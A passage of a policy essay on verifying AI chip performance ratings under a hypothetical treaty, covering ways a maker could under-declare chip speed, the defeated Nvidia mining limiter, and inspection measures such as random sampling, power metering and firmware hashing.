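The crudest way to rig the sample is to bring slow chips. Chips from the same factory differ slightly, and makers routinely sort them by the speed they can sustain. If top speeds vary with a standard deviation of 2 percent, the eight slowest chips in a thousand will average a little over 5 percent slower than the rest. Across a million chips with a true TPP of 16,000 each, that would hide the equivalent of more than 50,000 H100s.

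Disabling cores would hide more. Makers often sell chips with a few faulty cores switched off because it is cheaper than throwing the chips away, and Huawei could switch off good cores as well. With a quarter of its cores off, a chip with a TPP of 16,000 would test at 12,000, and a million such chips would hide computing power equal to about 250,000 H100s. The change might be permanent if Huawei had burned out a tiny fuse in the circuit, but if it had used a firmware setting, it could turn the cores on again after the session.

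The maker could also leave all the cores on and cap the clock or the power in firmware. This is the cheapest method, and it leaves no physical trace.

American export law already addresses products with features that the customer cannot use yet. A software key that lets a customer use hardware needs the same export permission as the hardware itself. A note to the rule excludes keys that "unlock dormant functionality", but adds that new or changed features may affect how BIS classifies the item. A treaty on chips would have to count dormant speed from the start, because the owner can unlock it with a few lines of code.

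### The limiter that Nvidia could not keep in place

In 2021 Nvidia tried to limit the speed of its own chips, and outsiders defeated the attempt. Cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards meant for gamers, so in February Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the driver software for its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining rate by about half. A journalist doubted that the driver alone could do this. Nvidia spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo replied that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*.

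Nvidia accidentally removed the mining limit within weeks. In mid-March it admitted that a driver for developers "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that lifted the limit on some machines, as Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports. A later driver restored it, and Nvidia put an improved version of the limit on nearly all the cards in that generation.

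NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, then got back 70 percent of full speed on the new version in August 2021 and 100 percent in May 2022. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* notes that the unlock still did not work on two card models and that a Polish website independently confirmed the result. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, another program got round the limit by mining two currencies at once, because the card limited only Ethereum mining and had spare capacity for other work.

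The cards slowed down for one recognisable program and ran others at full speed, so an inspector with varied tests could have spotted the limit. Ethereum mining depends mostly on how fast a card reads its memory, and a card that ran a memory test at full speed but mined at half the expected rate would have been suspicious. A state that wanted to hide a chip's speed would slow every program equally, leaving no such mismatch.

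The history is more useful for judging how long a firmware limit lasts. Nvidia's engineers already had code that removed the limit, as any maker's would, and outsiders with a financial motive managed to remove it in about 15 months. A rating based on a firmware limit would have been wrong from the day the code leaked. Nvidia had also announced the limit and was trying to keep it in place, whereas a state that under-declared a chip's performance would want to lift its limit later.

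### Checks on the samples

Choosing the samples at random stops the maker from deliberately bringing bad chips. The maker would list the serial numbers of every finished chip, and each team would write down a secret number. The teams would reveal their numbers at the same time and use the sum to pick eight chips from the list, so that neither side could steer the choice. BIS's H200 rule uses a simpler method, in which the laboratory picks its own sample from a batch.

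If Huawei slowed half of its stock, the chance that all eight sampled chips would be slow is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4 percent. With 80 percent of the stock slowed it is 17 percent, and with 90 percent it is 43 percent. A single normal chip among slow ones would be obvious. To be confident of avoiding detection, Huawei would have to slow practically every chip, and it would gain nothing from that unless it could undo the change later or build faster chips after the session.

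The next check is therefore to test chips already in use. Over a year, inspectors visiting data centres could pick 30 installed chips at random and time them running the session's programs. The table covers the case where some installed chips run a third faster than their rating.

| Share of installed chips that are faster | Chance that 30 tests find at least one | Extra computing power gained |
| --- | --- | --- |
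| 1% | 26% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 79% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 96% | 3.3% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 17% |

Inspectors thus need few tests to find a cheat that is large enough to matter, provided that the operator doesn't interfere. The operator could swap a chosen chip for a slow one on the way to the test bench, so inspectors would have to watch the route, as Americans watched the exits when Russia separated its missile stages. The operator could also restore the slow setting by remote command in seconds, before the inspectors reached the hall, so the two hours' notice that enrichment plants get would be far too long.

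Continuous power metering would help detect a rigged sample. Switching on a third more cores raises a chip's power draw by roughly a third, and getting the same speedup from a faster clock raises it much more. Inspectors would have good reason to ask why if a hall's power draw fell sharply every time they arrived.

At the end of each session, the two teams could seal two of the tested chips in a store that neither team can open alone, much as anti-doping laboratories keep a second bottle of an athlete's sample. If anyone later questioned the rating, the teams could retest a sealed chip, still in its original state, against new ones.

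Anyone who measures a valid speed above the rating can have the rating raised, so "valid" needs a careful definition. With the same 2 percent variation, the best of a thousand chips from an honest maker would run about 6 percent above the average. One buyer's result should therefore not be enough to raise the rating, but it could oblige the commission to test eight randomly chosen chips. Speeds that enthusiasts reach by using extreme cooling to push a chip beyond its normal clock should not count. But if the rule ignored every speed above the maker's power setting, an owner could declare a low setting and raise it later. To catch this, inspectors could check how much current the package's power connectors can carry, and ask for an explanation if a chip with a declared limit of 500 watts has connectors built for 1,000.

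A corrected rating is also too weak a penalty. An owner that loses only the advantage it should never have had might as well try. Suppose a false rating hides an amount g of computing power per chip, the chance of detection is q, and a caught owner must count an extra k × g per chip for as long as it cheated. Leaving aside what it gains before it is caught, cheating pays on average if

(1 − q) × g > q × k × g,

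that is, if k is smaller than (1 − q)/q. With an 80 percent chance of detection, a penalty of a quarter of the hidden amount is enough to deter. With a 25 percent chance it has to be three times the hidden amount.

The higher-result rule would also constrain the United States more than China. Nvidia's chips have thousands of independent owners, many of them abroad, who would gladly prove a treaty figure wrong. Huawei's customers are mostly Chinese companies with little to gain from embarrassing their government. To check Huawei's chips, American testers would have to rely on the few they could buy or rent abroad.

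### Where secrecy and checking conflict

Choosing samples at random requires a complete list of the stock, which reveals the maker's rate of production. The maker could avoid this fairly easily by putting a random label on each chip before the visitors see it and giving a neutral custodian a sealed list that matches labels to serial numbers. The visitors could still count the labels and learn the size of the stock on that day, but not the rate of production. American export rules allow a custodian in some cases. Sending unclassified technology under approved end-to-end encryption does not count as an export if the sender does not intend to store it in China or another country under an arms embargo and the custodian never receives the key.

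The die is harder to check, because the only sure way to count the cores that the maker has switched off is to open it, which reveals the layout to whoever opens it. That hardly matters for a chip on open sale. For a new Huawei chip, a neutral laboratory could open one sample and report only the number of cores and the area of the die. If China refused, the teams could agree to open one of the sealed chips after three years, when two or three newer generations had made the layout less valuable. Any fraud would then be discovered late, so the penalty would have to be larger. An honest maker that had switched off only faulty cores could show this by opening several chips, since faults fall in different places on each die.

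Even opening a chip would not reveal every change, because a factory can alter how a transistor behaves by changing the trace chemicals in its silicon, which leaves the visible layout the same. Baker and colleagues treat matching a scanned chip to its design files as an unsolved research problem. A solution would also require the maker to hand over those files, which are what it wants to protect.

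Firmware allows the best compromise between secrecy and inspection, because inspectors can check whether it has changed without reading it. Reading it might reveal a hidden speed limit, but it might also reveal a way to attack every chip of that type. On many boards the firmware is stored in a separate memory chip, and inspectors could use their own reader to copy the encrypted contents and compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. Every installed chip should have the same fingerprint as the session's samples. Inspectors need their own reader because a rigged chip could report a false fingerprint for itself.

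None of these compromises would reliably catch a limit that the maker built into every chip from the start and could lift with a secret command. The session's samples, the sealed chips and the installed ones would all have the same firmware and be equally slow. Die area would give only a hint, because an inefficient design with no hidden limit would also be slow for its size. An insider might reveal the limit. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes among their six methods, but note that the value of these programmes depends on how many accomplices a cheat needs and how loyal they are. A firmware limit might need only a small team.

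A country can't use such a reserve until it lifts the limit, and after that its chips draw more power and fail the next random test. If a quarter of each chip's speed were locked away and inspectors tested installed chips every 90 days, lifting the limit would give the country a third more computing power for about three months, which is long enough for one large training run.
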